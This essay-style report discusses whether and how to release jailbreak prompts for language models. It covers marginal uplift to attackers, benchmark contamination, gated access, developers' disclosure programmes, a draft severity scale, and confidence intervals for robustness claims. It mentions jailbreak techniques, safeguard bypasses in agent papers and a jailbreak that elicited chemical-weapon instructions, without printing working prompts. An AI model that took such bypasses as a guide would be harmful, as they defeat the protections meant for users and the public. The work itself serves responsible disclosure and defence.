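Suppose an attacker needs 20 hours to write an attack, one hour to find a similar one on a forum, or five minutes to copy one from a paper. The paper saves the attacker 55 minutes rather than 20 hours, because the attacker could have used the forum.

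Chao and colleagues defended their release partly by arguing that the code for most attacks was already public, so malicious users could produce attack prompts anyway. They added that search engines already offered most of the information their harmful requests were meant to elicit. The first argument is good for attacks with public code. The second applies only to the responses and doesn't justify publishing an attack prompt, because a reader can often reuse the attack with a more dangerous request.

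Souly and colleagues had a more precise rule for responses. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 seed prompts, and they chose only questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. They reasoned that other researchers could then publish models' answers without creating a new hazard. The rule concerns only the answers, not attack prompts.

The one-hour rule is sensible for a single answer but weaker for a large collection. A person spending an hour on each of the 313 questions would need about eight working weeks, but a reader could download the finished answers in seconds. The rule also limits what the benchmark can measure, because questions with easy answers cannot show whether a model would reveal something that is hard to find. A team testing for such knowledge therefore needs different grounds for publishing its results.

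Both release policies date from 2024, when a web search could replace much of what a chatbot offered. Models can now carry out long tasks as well as describe them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites a UK AISI test in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No search engine can do that, so a prompt that jailbreaks such a model could be far more useful to an attacker than one that jailbroke GPT-4.

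Some researchers have become more cautious as well. Kapoor and colleagues took their harmful requests from JailbreakBench but withheld their attack prompts, and Wu and colleagues withheld both their prompts and the model that wrote them. These are only two papers, but it is reasonable to treat harmful requests, which anyone can write, differently from the attacks that get models to answer them.

The attacker's alternatives have improved too. Souly and colleagues found that few of their 17 attacks worked well on three ordinary models, so they added an open-weight model whose makers had removed its safety training. This model often gave detailed answers to harmful requests. Anyone who can run such a model needs a jailbreak only for tasks it does badly. Jailbreaking a commercial model therefore probably gives an attacker almost no extra help with a phishing email, but it could help a lot with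 a long cyberattack.

### What defenders need, and when

The developer of a vulnerable model usually needs the exact prompt, but the team that found it can send it privately. Chao and colleagues shared their prompts and results with leading AI companies before publishing them. Private sharing works less well for an academic building a defence or a small company running an open-weight model, because the team may not know about them.

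Within two months of JailbreakBench's preliminary release, researchers elsewhere were using its attack prompts, harmful requests and instructions for the judge. This demand counts against the third premise, though some of those researchers could presumably have worked with controlled access.

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) argues that published code helps defenders because they have other work and little time, while attackers will always find time to rebuild an attack from a paper. As evidence of attackers' speed, it cites a report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had exploited more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure.

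The Rapid7 figure is also a reason to warn defenders before publishing anything. Lent and colleagues recommend telling the affected developer 60 to 90 days in advance and then releasing code where appropriate. That is often enough time to patch ordinary software, but a language model may need expensive retraining instead, so the weakness may still be there after 90 days.

The fourth premise is the least likely to be wrong. JailbreakBench includes prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a public collection whose website later went offline. Closing the site did not remove the text, because other people had copies. This was useful to researchers, but it also shows that a team could do little if it regretted a release.

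A team that is unsure has reason to wait, because it can publish a withheld prompt later but cannot recall a published one. In the meantime, though, other researchers can't build on the result, and the team may never return to the question. Setting a date for a second decision would help. The fourth premise also matters less for a prompt that no longer works anywhere, though that is hard to establish while people keep copies of old open-weight models.

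### Three replies to the argument

Security researchers have argued about publishing attack material since the 1990s. Supporters of responsible disclosure tell the maker about a flaw privately, allow time for a repair and publish afterwards. Supporters of full disclosure publish at once to force the people responsible to act, because a company can ignore a weakness that nobody else can demonstrate. Secrecy then keeps a bad defence in use while the people who rely on it wrongly believe they are safe. Lent and colleagues add that secrets are hard to keep.

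These are strong objections to saying nothing, but weaker ones to withholding the attack text, because a team can still name the model, publish the attack success rate and give the developer a deadline. That puts pressure on the developer without giving every reader a working attack, although it requires people to trust the reported success rate.

The most serious objection to withholding attack material is therefore that it makes results hard to check. Souly and colleagues could show that the attack with the reported 43% success rate was mostly ineffective because they had enough detail to repeat it. They also compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. The crudest judge, which only searched for refusal phrases, scored the responses 0.48 points higher than people did on a scale from 0 to 1. A reader who sees only a success rate cannot detect an error of that size.

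Withholding attack prompts makes it easier for a team to exaggerate its results, and leaves honest teams unable to prove that they haven't. Publishing the harmless parts of the test helps, and letting outsiders examine the rest helps more. If nobody outside the team can check a result, the team should claim less and readers should give the result less weight.

The remaining argument for publishing is that withholding a simple attack is pointless because somebody else will soon find it. If a student could rediscover an attack in an afternoon, secrecy delays a competent attacker by about that long. But defenders could then rebuild the attack from a one-sentence description, so they don't need the text either. Lent and colleagues would answer that defenders may not have an afternoon to spare. That is fair, but a private message to the developer would also save that time.

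Less skilled attackers also matter. Happe and colleagues argue that AI has sharply reduced the skill needed to use offensive tools, so people who could not have built an attack can now use a ready-made one. They conclude that a tool's makers should withhold it if it lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it helps defence. This is the right comparison, but nobody can measure either side very precisely.

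### Why public prompts make poor tests

Test-set contamination is a separate reason to withhold prompts, even harmless ones. Developers can train a model on public prompts, which lowers the attack success rate without necessarily making it harder to attack the model in other ways.

In JailbreakBench, a popular public attack template succeeded on 90% of harmful requests to Vicuna, an open-weight model, and on none of those to GPT-4. Chao and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably patched GPT-4 against it because it was so popular. Testing GPT-4 with that template alone would have made the model seem very hard to jailbreak, but the strongest attack in the paper succeeded against it 78% of the time.

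The patch is only a guess at the cause. The template also failed every time on Llama 2, another open-weight model, even though the strongest attack on that model had a 90% success rate. Whatever caused the failures, a score of 0% on a well-known prompt gave almost no indication of how well either model would resist other attacks.

Chao and colleagues expected developers to train on their published prompts and gave this as a reason for publishing them. Such training may well make models safer, but it spoils those prompts as a test. A team with a large corpus can serve both purposes by dividing it. Suppose it splits 400 prompts at random, publishes 200 and keeps 200 sealed. A year later, it tests a new model:

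| Half of the corpus | Attacks that succeed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Sealed | 40 of 200 | 20% |

The gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing on the published half alone would have made the model look four times safer than it was. MLCommons, an industry consortium, also keeps some of its safety benchmark's prompts private.

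If the two rates were equal, the team could rule out a large effect of training on the published half, but it couldn't conclude that the model was robust, because both halves use the same kinds of attack. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks not adapted to a defence give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate.

Sealed prompts also become less useful for testing over time, because each test of a commercial model sends them to its developer. A team therefore needs a supply of new prompts and a rule for retiring old ones. Once a prompt is retired, contamination is no longer a reason to withhold it, so the team can decide whether to publish it based only on how dangerous it is.

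Attackers can target the judge in the same way. If they know which model will grade the responses, they can search for text that the model wrongly labels harmful. Chao and colleagues therefore barred people from using the benchmark's judge to develop the attacks or defences they submit. But the judge is public, so the rule depends partly on submitters' honesty, and the researchers reserved the right to check submissions by hand.

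### What researchers do in practice

Three surveys show how researchers in neighbouring fields report these decisions, though none is specifically about jailbreak papers. Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, covered every 2024 paper from four leading security conferences and interviewed 24 researchers. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined papers that introduce AI agents for breaking into computer systems.

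| Survey | Papers | What the papers contain |
|---|---|---|
| Lent and colleagues | 80, from 2019–2024 | 41 have no discussion of ethics; none reports telling a developer before publication; 36% offer no usable code |
| Sri Ramulu and colleagues | 1,154, from 2024 | 839 have no discussion of ethics; 257 mention disclosing flaws; 159 discuss balancing or reducing risks |
| Happe and Cito | 54, from 2023–2026 | 31 recognise possible misuse; 8 report a concrete countermeasure |

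Researchers are probably less careless than these figures suggest. Most of the 839 papers that didn't discuss ethics contained theory, proofs, system designs or detection methods, and neither studied people nor reported specific flaws. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics. Many of the papers in Lent and colleagues' sample attacked old models that the researchers ran themselves, so it was often unclear whom they should have told. The missing code also includes broken links and empty folders, which are unlikely to reflect a decision to withhold code for safety.

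Researchers can also make decisions that their published papers leave out. The people Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed generally wanted to do ethical research but differed in the values they applied and the decisions they reached. Several wanted to balance harm against benefit, and one thought it might even be unethical to avoid a small harm if the research would do a lot of good.

Happe and Cito also compared 27 papers that had released code or attack prompts with 27 that had not. Four papers in each group reported a concrete countermeasure. The four with a release gave advice on defending against AI attackers in particular, while the only concrete countermeasure in the other group was withholding the material. If general security advice also counts, the figures are 11 for the papers with a release and seven for the others, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups this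 small.

Happe and Cito's comparison does not show that openness makes researchers more careful. Of the 27 papers without a release, 23 did not mention whether the code was available, and only four gave a security reason or offered restricted access. The comparison was therefore mostly between researchers who released their work and researchers who never raised the subject. Four papers are too few to show what deliberate withholding does.

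They also found that in nine of the 54 papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards to make their agent work, and in none of the nine did they mention reporting this to the model's provider. Any researchers who didn't report it kept the weakness from the people best placed to fix it, apparently because they saw the bypass as routine rather than because they wanted to keep it secret.

### What conferences ask about safeguards

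Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. USENIX Security has the strictest rules, requiring authors to identify who might be affected, weigh the harms and benefits, and describe how they reduced the risks or list those that remain. Two of the others give only a sentence or two of guidance.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects any paper without a completed checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. One item covers safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. For dataset papers, NeurIPS (2026) also requires a machine-readable description of the data's creation, limitations and intended uses. The description should prevent some accidental misuse, but it won't stop anyone who wants to attack a model.

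ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for many language-technology conferences, suggests that authors consider citing earlier work on reducing the risks of their research, for example by restricting the release of models or providing defences as well as attacks. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers now include their completed checklists. An empty answer is more embarrassing as a result, because readers can compare the checklist with what the authors released.

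Happe and Cito doubt that the security conferences' rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a risk without reducing it. They want conferences to ask authors directly about the conditions of release and what they have done to help defenders. Happe and colleagues would also ask whether a release can be reversed and how easily others could use the work. For a jailbreak paper, these questions are more useful than a general one about ethics, because the authors would have to say who can get the prompts.

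### An open-weight model that nobody can patch

Suppose a team finds an attack on an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The developer can release a better version but cannot repair the existing copies. Someone who runs their own copy gains little from the attack prompt, because known methods can remove the model's safeguards altogether. The prompt is more useful against someone else's service, such as a bank's chatbot built on the same model, because an outsider cannot change the chatbot's weights.

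Publishing the prompt would put the services that use the model at risk, possibly for years. The team should tell the developer, contact the site that hosts the weights, and warn any large users it can identify. It can then publish the model's name, the success rate and advice on filtering. The usual 60-to-90-day deadline suits the warning but not the prompt, since no patch will reach the old copies of the model by then. The prompt should stay under controlled access unless the model falls out of use.

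### A trick that is ten years old

Now suppose the attack adapts a trick that people used against spam filters ten years ago and that appears in textbooks. The second premise largely fails, because an attacker would learn nothing new from seeing the trick named. The team should name it and cite the original source, so that developers can see they have missed a known problem.

Knowing that the trick still works on a particular commercial model may help an attacker, so the team should tell the model's developer before publishing. Automation can also make an old trick more dangerous. Happe and colleagues warn that small improvements can matter, even if they aren't scientifically novel, when they make attacks cheaper. A program that applies the trick to thousands of requests might do that. The team can explain the trick and demonstrate it with a harmless stand-in, but should assess the program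 separately.

### A new attack that works on several companies' models

The case for withholding is strongest for a new attack that works on the models of several companies. Attackers cannot find the attack by searching, it gives them access to the most capable systems, and fixing one company's model leaves the others exposed. The team should withhold the prompts and any program that generates them.

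It should also tell all the affected companies at the same time, since a visible repair by one could reveal the attack before the others know about it. Lent and colleagues point out that researchers can easily add more models to an experiment but must deal with each company personally to report a flaw. They cite a team that found a way to steal part of a commercial language model, reported it to OpenAI, and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

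With five companies, the slowest could delay publication indefinitely, so the team needs a fixed date. On that date it should publish the fact that the attack exists, how many models it affected and which companies say they have fixed it. Even the name of the attack family may be too much detail if a skilled reader could rebuild the attack from it. Other researchers will have to take much on trust, which is a real loss, so the team should arrange for at least one outside group to repeat the test before the paper appears.

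## Giving access to auditors, researchers and developers

Outside groups need the prompts to repeat a test, so a team that withholds them has to decide who may have them and on what terms. Controlled access means releasing withheld material to approved people under stated conditions. Someone has to judge each request against criteria that applicants can read in advance, set the terms of use and record who received what.

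In an open release, anyone can download the material without approval. An author who offers material "on request" commits to less than it seems, because they usually give no criteria for approving a request and no deadline for answering it. An applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether the author refused the request or never opened the email.

A team has a separate duty to notify the affected developer so that the developer can repair its model. Even prompt notification does not by itself allow anyone else to check the team's paper.

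Auditors, researchers and developers need different material. An auditor who wants to check an attack success rate needs both the successful and failed attempts, with the judge's labels. A developer needs the prompts that worked on its own model and needs to know exactly which version was tested. A researcher building a defence needs many varied prompts, but often doesn't need the responses.

### The MLCommons policy

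*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a policy. The benchmark tests eight open-weight models on 11 hazard categories. Its main measure is the Resilience Gap, which is how much a model's share of safe responses falls when testers add attacks to the seed prompts.

| Material | Public | For authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade and Resilience Gap; results by hazard and by attack category for all models together | Each model's results by hazard and by attack category |
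| Attacks | The classification of attack types | The specific attacks, prompts, templates, settings and code |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rubric, rules and measured error rates | The models inside it, their instructions and the thresholds |
| Records | None | Prompts, responses, human labels and scores |

Much of the secret material was originally public. MLCommons took the attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and the 264 seed prompts from an open practice set of about 12,000. But it also tried various settings for each attack on three models and kept the settings that succeeded most often. Publishing the resulting list would save attackers that work and spoil the test.

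The policy promises access to "authorized auditors" and trusted researchers. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack code. This is better than no review, but a member is not a complete outsider, and several of the paper's authors work for companies that build models, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Maple and colleagues give no criteria, application procedure or timetable for access, so a sceptical academic can't tell in advance whether MLCommons would give them access.

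MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible, because nobody can recall a published result. It therefore judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow, rather than by the harm that would typically follow. For each hazard it considered:

- how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be;
- whether the content has any lawful purpose;
- whether attackers mainly lack information or material resources;
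- how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

The word "realistically" matters here, because almost any result looks too dangerous to publish if one may imagine any consequence at all.

Results for indiscriminate weapons received close scrutiny because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and hard to contain, and because a lack of specialised knowledge holds most attackers back. An attacker could use a table showing which model helps most often with weapons to decide which model to try first. MLCommons therefore expects never to publish results for this hazard in more detail than combined figures for all the models.

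Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because its content has no lawful purpose, but MLCommons reached a different conclusion. Child-safety experts advised that publishing results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons expects to do so in future releases. I would have guessed the opposite, so it is worth asking the people who deal with a harm before deciding what to withhold.

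For version 1.0, MLCommons withheld each model's hazard-level results in all 11 categories. A member organisation had suggested publishing results this sensitive only with margins of error, and MLCommons adopted that condition. Version 1.0 cannot meet it, partly because its automated judge still makes too many mistakes.

The developers of the eight models had 14 days' notice of publication. They could have stopped it only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. Two weeks is enough time to reply to the results but not to retrain a model. Developers need much more than this when somebody has found a new attack.

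### Four smaller arrangements

Four other projects from 2026 also restrict part of their material, but in each one, something unrestricted reveals some of the restricted material.

Young and Moody planned to put their 1,554 requests for malicious code in a gated dataset on Hugging Face when the final version of their paper appears. "Bona fide researchers" may apply to download the prompts and use them to measure refusals, train models to refuse or study how refusal works inside a model, but not to train a model to write more malware. Every prompt comes from a public benchmark, so a rejected applicant can still get the originals. The gate therefore mainly restricts access to the cleaned and sorted collection, which is probably enough.

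Young and Moody also promise that if someone who wrote one of the original benchmarks asks for a prompt's removal, they will reply within five business days and remove the text within 30 days, keeping only the labels and identifiers. The 30-day limit is not a notice period for developers, though readers could mistake it for one.

Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts from ADVERSA and invited researchers to request them from him. But he lists the model that wrote them among his releases, so anyone with the hardware to run it could produce similar prompts without asking. He told none of the three providers before publishing, because the general methods were already known and he had found no new technical flaw. This reason is weak, because a provider may know about a method without knowing that its current model is still vulnerable to it.

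0DIN, a Mozilla project that collects reports of flaws in AI models, publishes a dataset with two levels of detail. In *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*, Thal (2026) reports that most records contain only the affected model, the type of flaw, the finder's name and a summary of the risk. A small "vetted allowlist" also includes the prompts, the model's responses and patterns for detecting the attack. The vetting covers records rather than readers, and the dataset's licence lets anyone copy and share it with credit, so any record that passes review is released openly.

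The last project, PAST2HARM, concerns models that generate images. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, released all the jailbreak prompts but only a few of the images, and offers the rest to vetted safety researchers under a data use agreement. Restricting the images makes sense because a forged newspaper page or a sexual image does harm without further use of a model. But people can use the published prompts to generate new images. Mukhopadhyay notified OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI before submitting the paper, but had no confirmation of a fix at the time of writing.

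| Arrangement | Who decides | Stated test | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | MLCommons | "Authorized" or "trusted" | Full evidence kept; one review reported |
| Young and Moody | The two maintainers | "Bona fide" researcher with a permitted use | Requests made through the hub |
| Owiredu-Ashley | The author | "Verified" researcher, for summaries of two withheld goals | None described |
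| Thal | 0DIN's reviewers | Applies to records, not readers | A dated manifest for each weekly release |
| Mukhopadhyay | Apparently the author | "Vetted" researcher | The signed agreement |

None of these projects explains how it decides which applicants to trust. 0DIN keeps the best public record, but it lists what 0DIN released without showing who has the material.

### How one author can check a requester

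A single author has no committee, and usually no lawyer, to help decide who gets access. A university email address, the obvious thing to require, proves little about an applicant. Owiredu-Ashley, for example, describes himself as an independent researcher and gives a university address. Requiring such an address would admit anyone with a student account and exclude capable people without one.

A better check takes perhaps an hour:

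1. Find the requester's address independently, on an employer's website or an earlier paper, and write to it. This catches simple impersonation.
2. Ask which claim the requester wants to check, and send only what that requires. Someone who doubts the judge needs responses and labels, but may not need a single attack prompt.
3. Ask for a second signature from somebody who would have to answer for misuse, such as a supervisor or a research office.
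4. Put a different canary string in each recipient's copy, and record the date and the items sent.

An independent researcher may have nobody to provide the second signature. A reference from an established researcher who has worked with them is a reasonable substitute. The canary string helps trace a careless leak, but anyone who leaks the file deliberately can remove the string first.

These checks can establish who is asking for the file, but not what they will do with it. That is enough for mild material. If the material could help somebody cause serious harm, one author should not decide alone, and should ask a university or a benchmark organisation to hold the files. The author can also run the requester's test on the closed machine and return only the labels. This works for a requester who wants to compare two judges, but not for one who suspects the author of inventing the results.

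The author also has a conflict of interest, since the people with the best reasons to request access are often the author's critics. Publishing the number of requests, approvals and refusals each year would at least show if nobody ever got access.

### What happens when a researcher reports a jailbreak

Coordinated disclosure is responsible disclosure with an agreed period of silence before publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who find jailbreaks seldom have this option. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a non-profit for AI safety research, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They know the process from the researcher's side and would benefit from the changes they propose. Much of what follows about developers' terms relies on their August 2026 account.

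They found that only Anthropic and OpenAI offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bug bounties, which pay people for finding jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their work for grading against a rubric that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers only jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around its models, and the company decides awards at its discretion.

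The NDAs have no end date. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless it expressly consents to disclosure. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think it is unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company under such an agreement may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. This uncertainty is the worst feature of the terms, because jailbreaks that work on several models most need sharing.

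Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any flaw-reporting programmes they have. SpaceXAI gives an email address for safety problems, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

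An older HackerOne notice, *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, invited anyone to email Anthropic about safety problems, including people outside the bounty. But having an address for reports doesn't ensure that a company will pay attention to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that they had to contact people they knew inside companies to get attention. Even FAR.AI, which has many such contacts, found that developers disputed the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for repairs and didn't guarantee that they would act.

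Anthropic's newest channel, which covers jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking, is much more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, though they aren't paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the channel after the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model. The channel shows that a developer can accept reports without demanding permanent silence, and it would be even more useful if it covered weapons.

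### Why developers set these terms

The best reason for confidentiality is that a jailbreak can do serious harm if it becomes public before the developer has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. Developers could add that a fixed jailbreak may still work after small changes or on a later model. But these are reasons to hide only the prompt. An agreement that also hides the jailbreak's existence protects the company's reputation as well, whether or not anyone intended that.

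Google does not think disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

Both may be right about different jailbreaks. Updating a filter to catch a new pattern can sometimes be quick, while fixing a weakness in the model itself may require retraining. A slow repair is a reason to keep the jailbreak private for longer, but researchers still need somewhere to send the report, because Google can't start repairing a weakness it hasn't heard about.

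Barton-Cooper and Gleave could use Google's existing tools to mark a response as unsafe or report it as illegal, but not to describe the method that produced it. One form warned that Google might take no action.

They also suspect that developers fear liability, because a record of a reported danger could help someone who later sues for negligence. Legal scholars have described this incentive, and OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability, though it later retreated from that position. Their evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show that a company ignored a particular report for legal reasons. An understaffed safety team would also explain SpaceXAI's silence.

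### Agreeing how serious a jailbreak is

Developers and researchers often disagree about how severe a finding is, and each side has an interest in the answer. Researchers want credit and payment, while developers like to say that their models withstood testing. A shared severity scale would make these disagreements more specific.

Anthropic began work on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and hopes, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, that it will help developers rank new findings and explain the risk to governments. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. As Anthropic describes it, an assessor scores four things:

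- **Capability gain**: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth**: how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation**: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability**: how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

The sum gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for example if no repair is likely soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been.

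Capability gain is similar to the marginal uplift that matters when deciding whether to publish a prompt, and it changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output scores zero.

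The discoverability score gives the maximum to a method that is already public, but can give zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. This is correct as a measure of current danger. But if a company used the level to decide which report to fix first, a researcher who kept a jailbreak confidential could wait longer for a fix than one who posted it online. Assessors can correct for this by raising the level, and a company could also rank reports by how much harm the method would do if it leaked.

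The scale is an early draft and covers only cybersecurity. Agreeing on a level would also not settle how long the developer may take or when the researcher may publish.

### Proposals for a shared system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. NDAs should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers give a general account once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. The NDAs should also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies. Developers should publish their severity rubrics, ideally with appeals to an independent expert. Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Developers should regularly share jailbreaks and repairs with one another. Some have already agreed to do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

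The change to NDAs is the most valuable of these and probably the least burdensome. It would keep the dangerous text secret, and developers would give up little except control over bad news.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house that takes in reports, grades them, tells every affected company at once and supports publication after a limited period. It would also pay researchers from a fund provided by developers, and publish figures on how long repairs take. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988 and that no single company can use to suppress a finding indefinitely.

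In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Researchers who use it don't have to find the right person at every company, but developers can still choose not to respond.

A clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, including some with no foreseeable fix, so a single break-in could expose them all. CERT/CC's precedent does not settle this problem. The clearing house would need the same storage rules as any adversarial safety corpus, and it should delete each prompt once the affected companies have what they need.

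### A jailbreak that works on three providers' models

Suppose a university team finds a jailbreak that makes three companies' models help with fraud. Provider A runs a bounty that requires an NDA. Provider B takes reports from anyone and lets researchers tell other companies. Provider C has no channel for reporting jailbreaks.

Before signing the NDA for A's bounty and submitting the jailbreak, the team should ask A for written permission to warn B and C. Otherwise, it may need A's consent to warn them afterwards. If A refuses or does not answer within a week, the team can give up the money and send A an ordinary report outside the bounty. A team that has already signed needs A's consent, or legal advice, before it tells anyone else.

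The team then contacts all three on the same day. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks for separate reports to each organisation when a flaw affects several AI services. The policy concerns information systems rather than jailbreaks, but the advice works equally well here. The team sends each company the prompts that worked on its own model, the version, the dates and the number of attempts. It also tells each company that the problem affects other providers and when it intends to publish. No company needs the harmful responses from its competitors' models.

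C is harder to reach. The team can write to C's security address, but it should leave out the raw prompt because it doesn't know who reads the mail. The message should describe the type of harm and how often the jailbreak worked, and ask for a named contact and a secure way to send the rest. At the same time, the team can submit a similar summary through FLARE-AI so that CERT/CC can try its own contacts. If nobody at C has answered after two weeks, the team can ask A and B whether they can pass on a warning.

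Suppose the team plans to publish 90 days after the first reports, and by then A and B say they have repaired their models. The team should retest both models, within whatever permission it has, using some prompts it never sent to A or B, in case the models have only learned to refuse the reported ones.

C has still not replied. The team can publish the general finding without the prompts, but it has to decide whether to name C. If it names A and B as repaired, readers who know which three models it tested can identify C. Naming C would point attackers to a vulnerable model, but it would also let C's customers know that they may need filters of their own. If the jailbreak helps with fraud, I would give C two more weeks' notice and then name it, since an attacker would still have to find the method. If it gives real help with a chemical weapon, the team should name none of the three models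 and report the problem to a government body that can compel C to respond.

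## How to state what a robustness test shows

After deciding who may see its prompts, a team still has to tell everyone else what the test found. No test can support the claim that "the model is robust to jailbreaks", because that claim covers every way of running the model and every attack, including attacks nobody has written yet.

A bounded claim states a result together with the conditions under which the team obtained it. For an invented test of one hosted model, it might read:

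> From 2 to 6 November 2026, the team tested Model A (version of 14 October) through its developer's API, at the default temperature and without a system prompt. It applied three published attacks to 50 fraud requests and sent each of the 150 attack prompts twice. A local judge flagged 15 of the 300 responses (5%). After correcting for the judge's errors, the team estimated the rate of harmful responses at 2.3%, with a 95% interval from 0 to about 9%. The test did not cover attacks adapted to this model, longer conversations, other languages or other harms.

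This is much less quotable than the original sentence, but another team could repeat the test and show that the claim is wrong.

### The parts of a bounded claim

| Part | In the example | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Model A, version of 14 October | Whether the team tested the product they use |
| Date | 2–6 November 2026 | Whether the provider has changed anything since |
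| Settings | Default temperature, no system prompt, tools off | Whether the result applies to their own setup |
| Threat model | An outsider who sends single prompts and has not studied the safeguards | How capable an attacker the model withstood |
| Attack set and budget | Three published attacks, two attempts per prompt | How hard the team tried |
| Seeds | 50 fraud requests | Which harms the result covers |
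| Judge | A named local classifier with measured error rates | What counted as harmful, and how often the label was wrong |
| Metric | Share of responses | Whether 5% refers to responses or requests |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 0 to about 9% | How far chance could have moved the result |
| Exclusions | Adapted attacks, longer conversations, other languages and harms | What remains untested |

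The threat model describes what the attacker knows, what they can do and what resources they have. The attacker in the example is weak. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, might succeed far more often, as it did against the models trained to avoid the word "purple".

The metric is easy to leave vague. The 15 harmful responses are 5% of all responses, but they could have come from as few as three of the 50 requests or as many as 15. The attacks could therefore have broken anywhere from 6% to 30% of the requests at least once.

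### No failures in 100 trials

Suppose that none of 100 independent trials produces a harmful response. The attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through all 100 trials without a failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

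A test with no failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same figure, which makes tests easy to plan. Claiming a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

When a test finds some failures, the Clopper–Pearson interval, the usual exact method, gives a lower and an upper bound on the failure rate. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the reliability of safety evaluations, gives the example of 75 successful attacks on 150 prompts. The measured rate is 50%, and the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. If a second model had a failure rate of 56% on a test of the same size, nobody could say with much confidence which model was safer.

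Common safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use only part of one. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers chose them. With 25 successes in 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 36% to 64%. Few papers report a confidence interval.

Small samples are understandable, because one widely used attack needs 256,000 passes through the target model for each prompt at its default settings, which is more than many university groups can afford. But when every paper uses a different subset, the next group has to rerun all the earlier methods to compare results, so the field uses more compute overall. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each new dataset include a small fixed subset for preliminary tests, and that researchers run the full set before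 making their main claims. This seems right, provided that reviewers don't start to accept the small subset as enough.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

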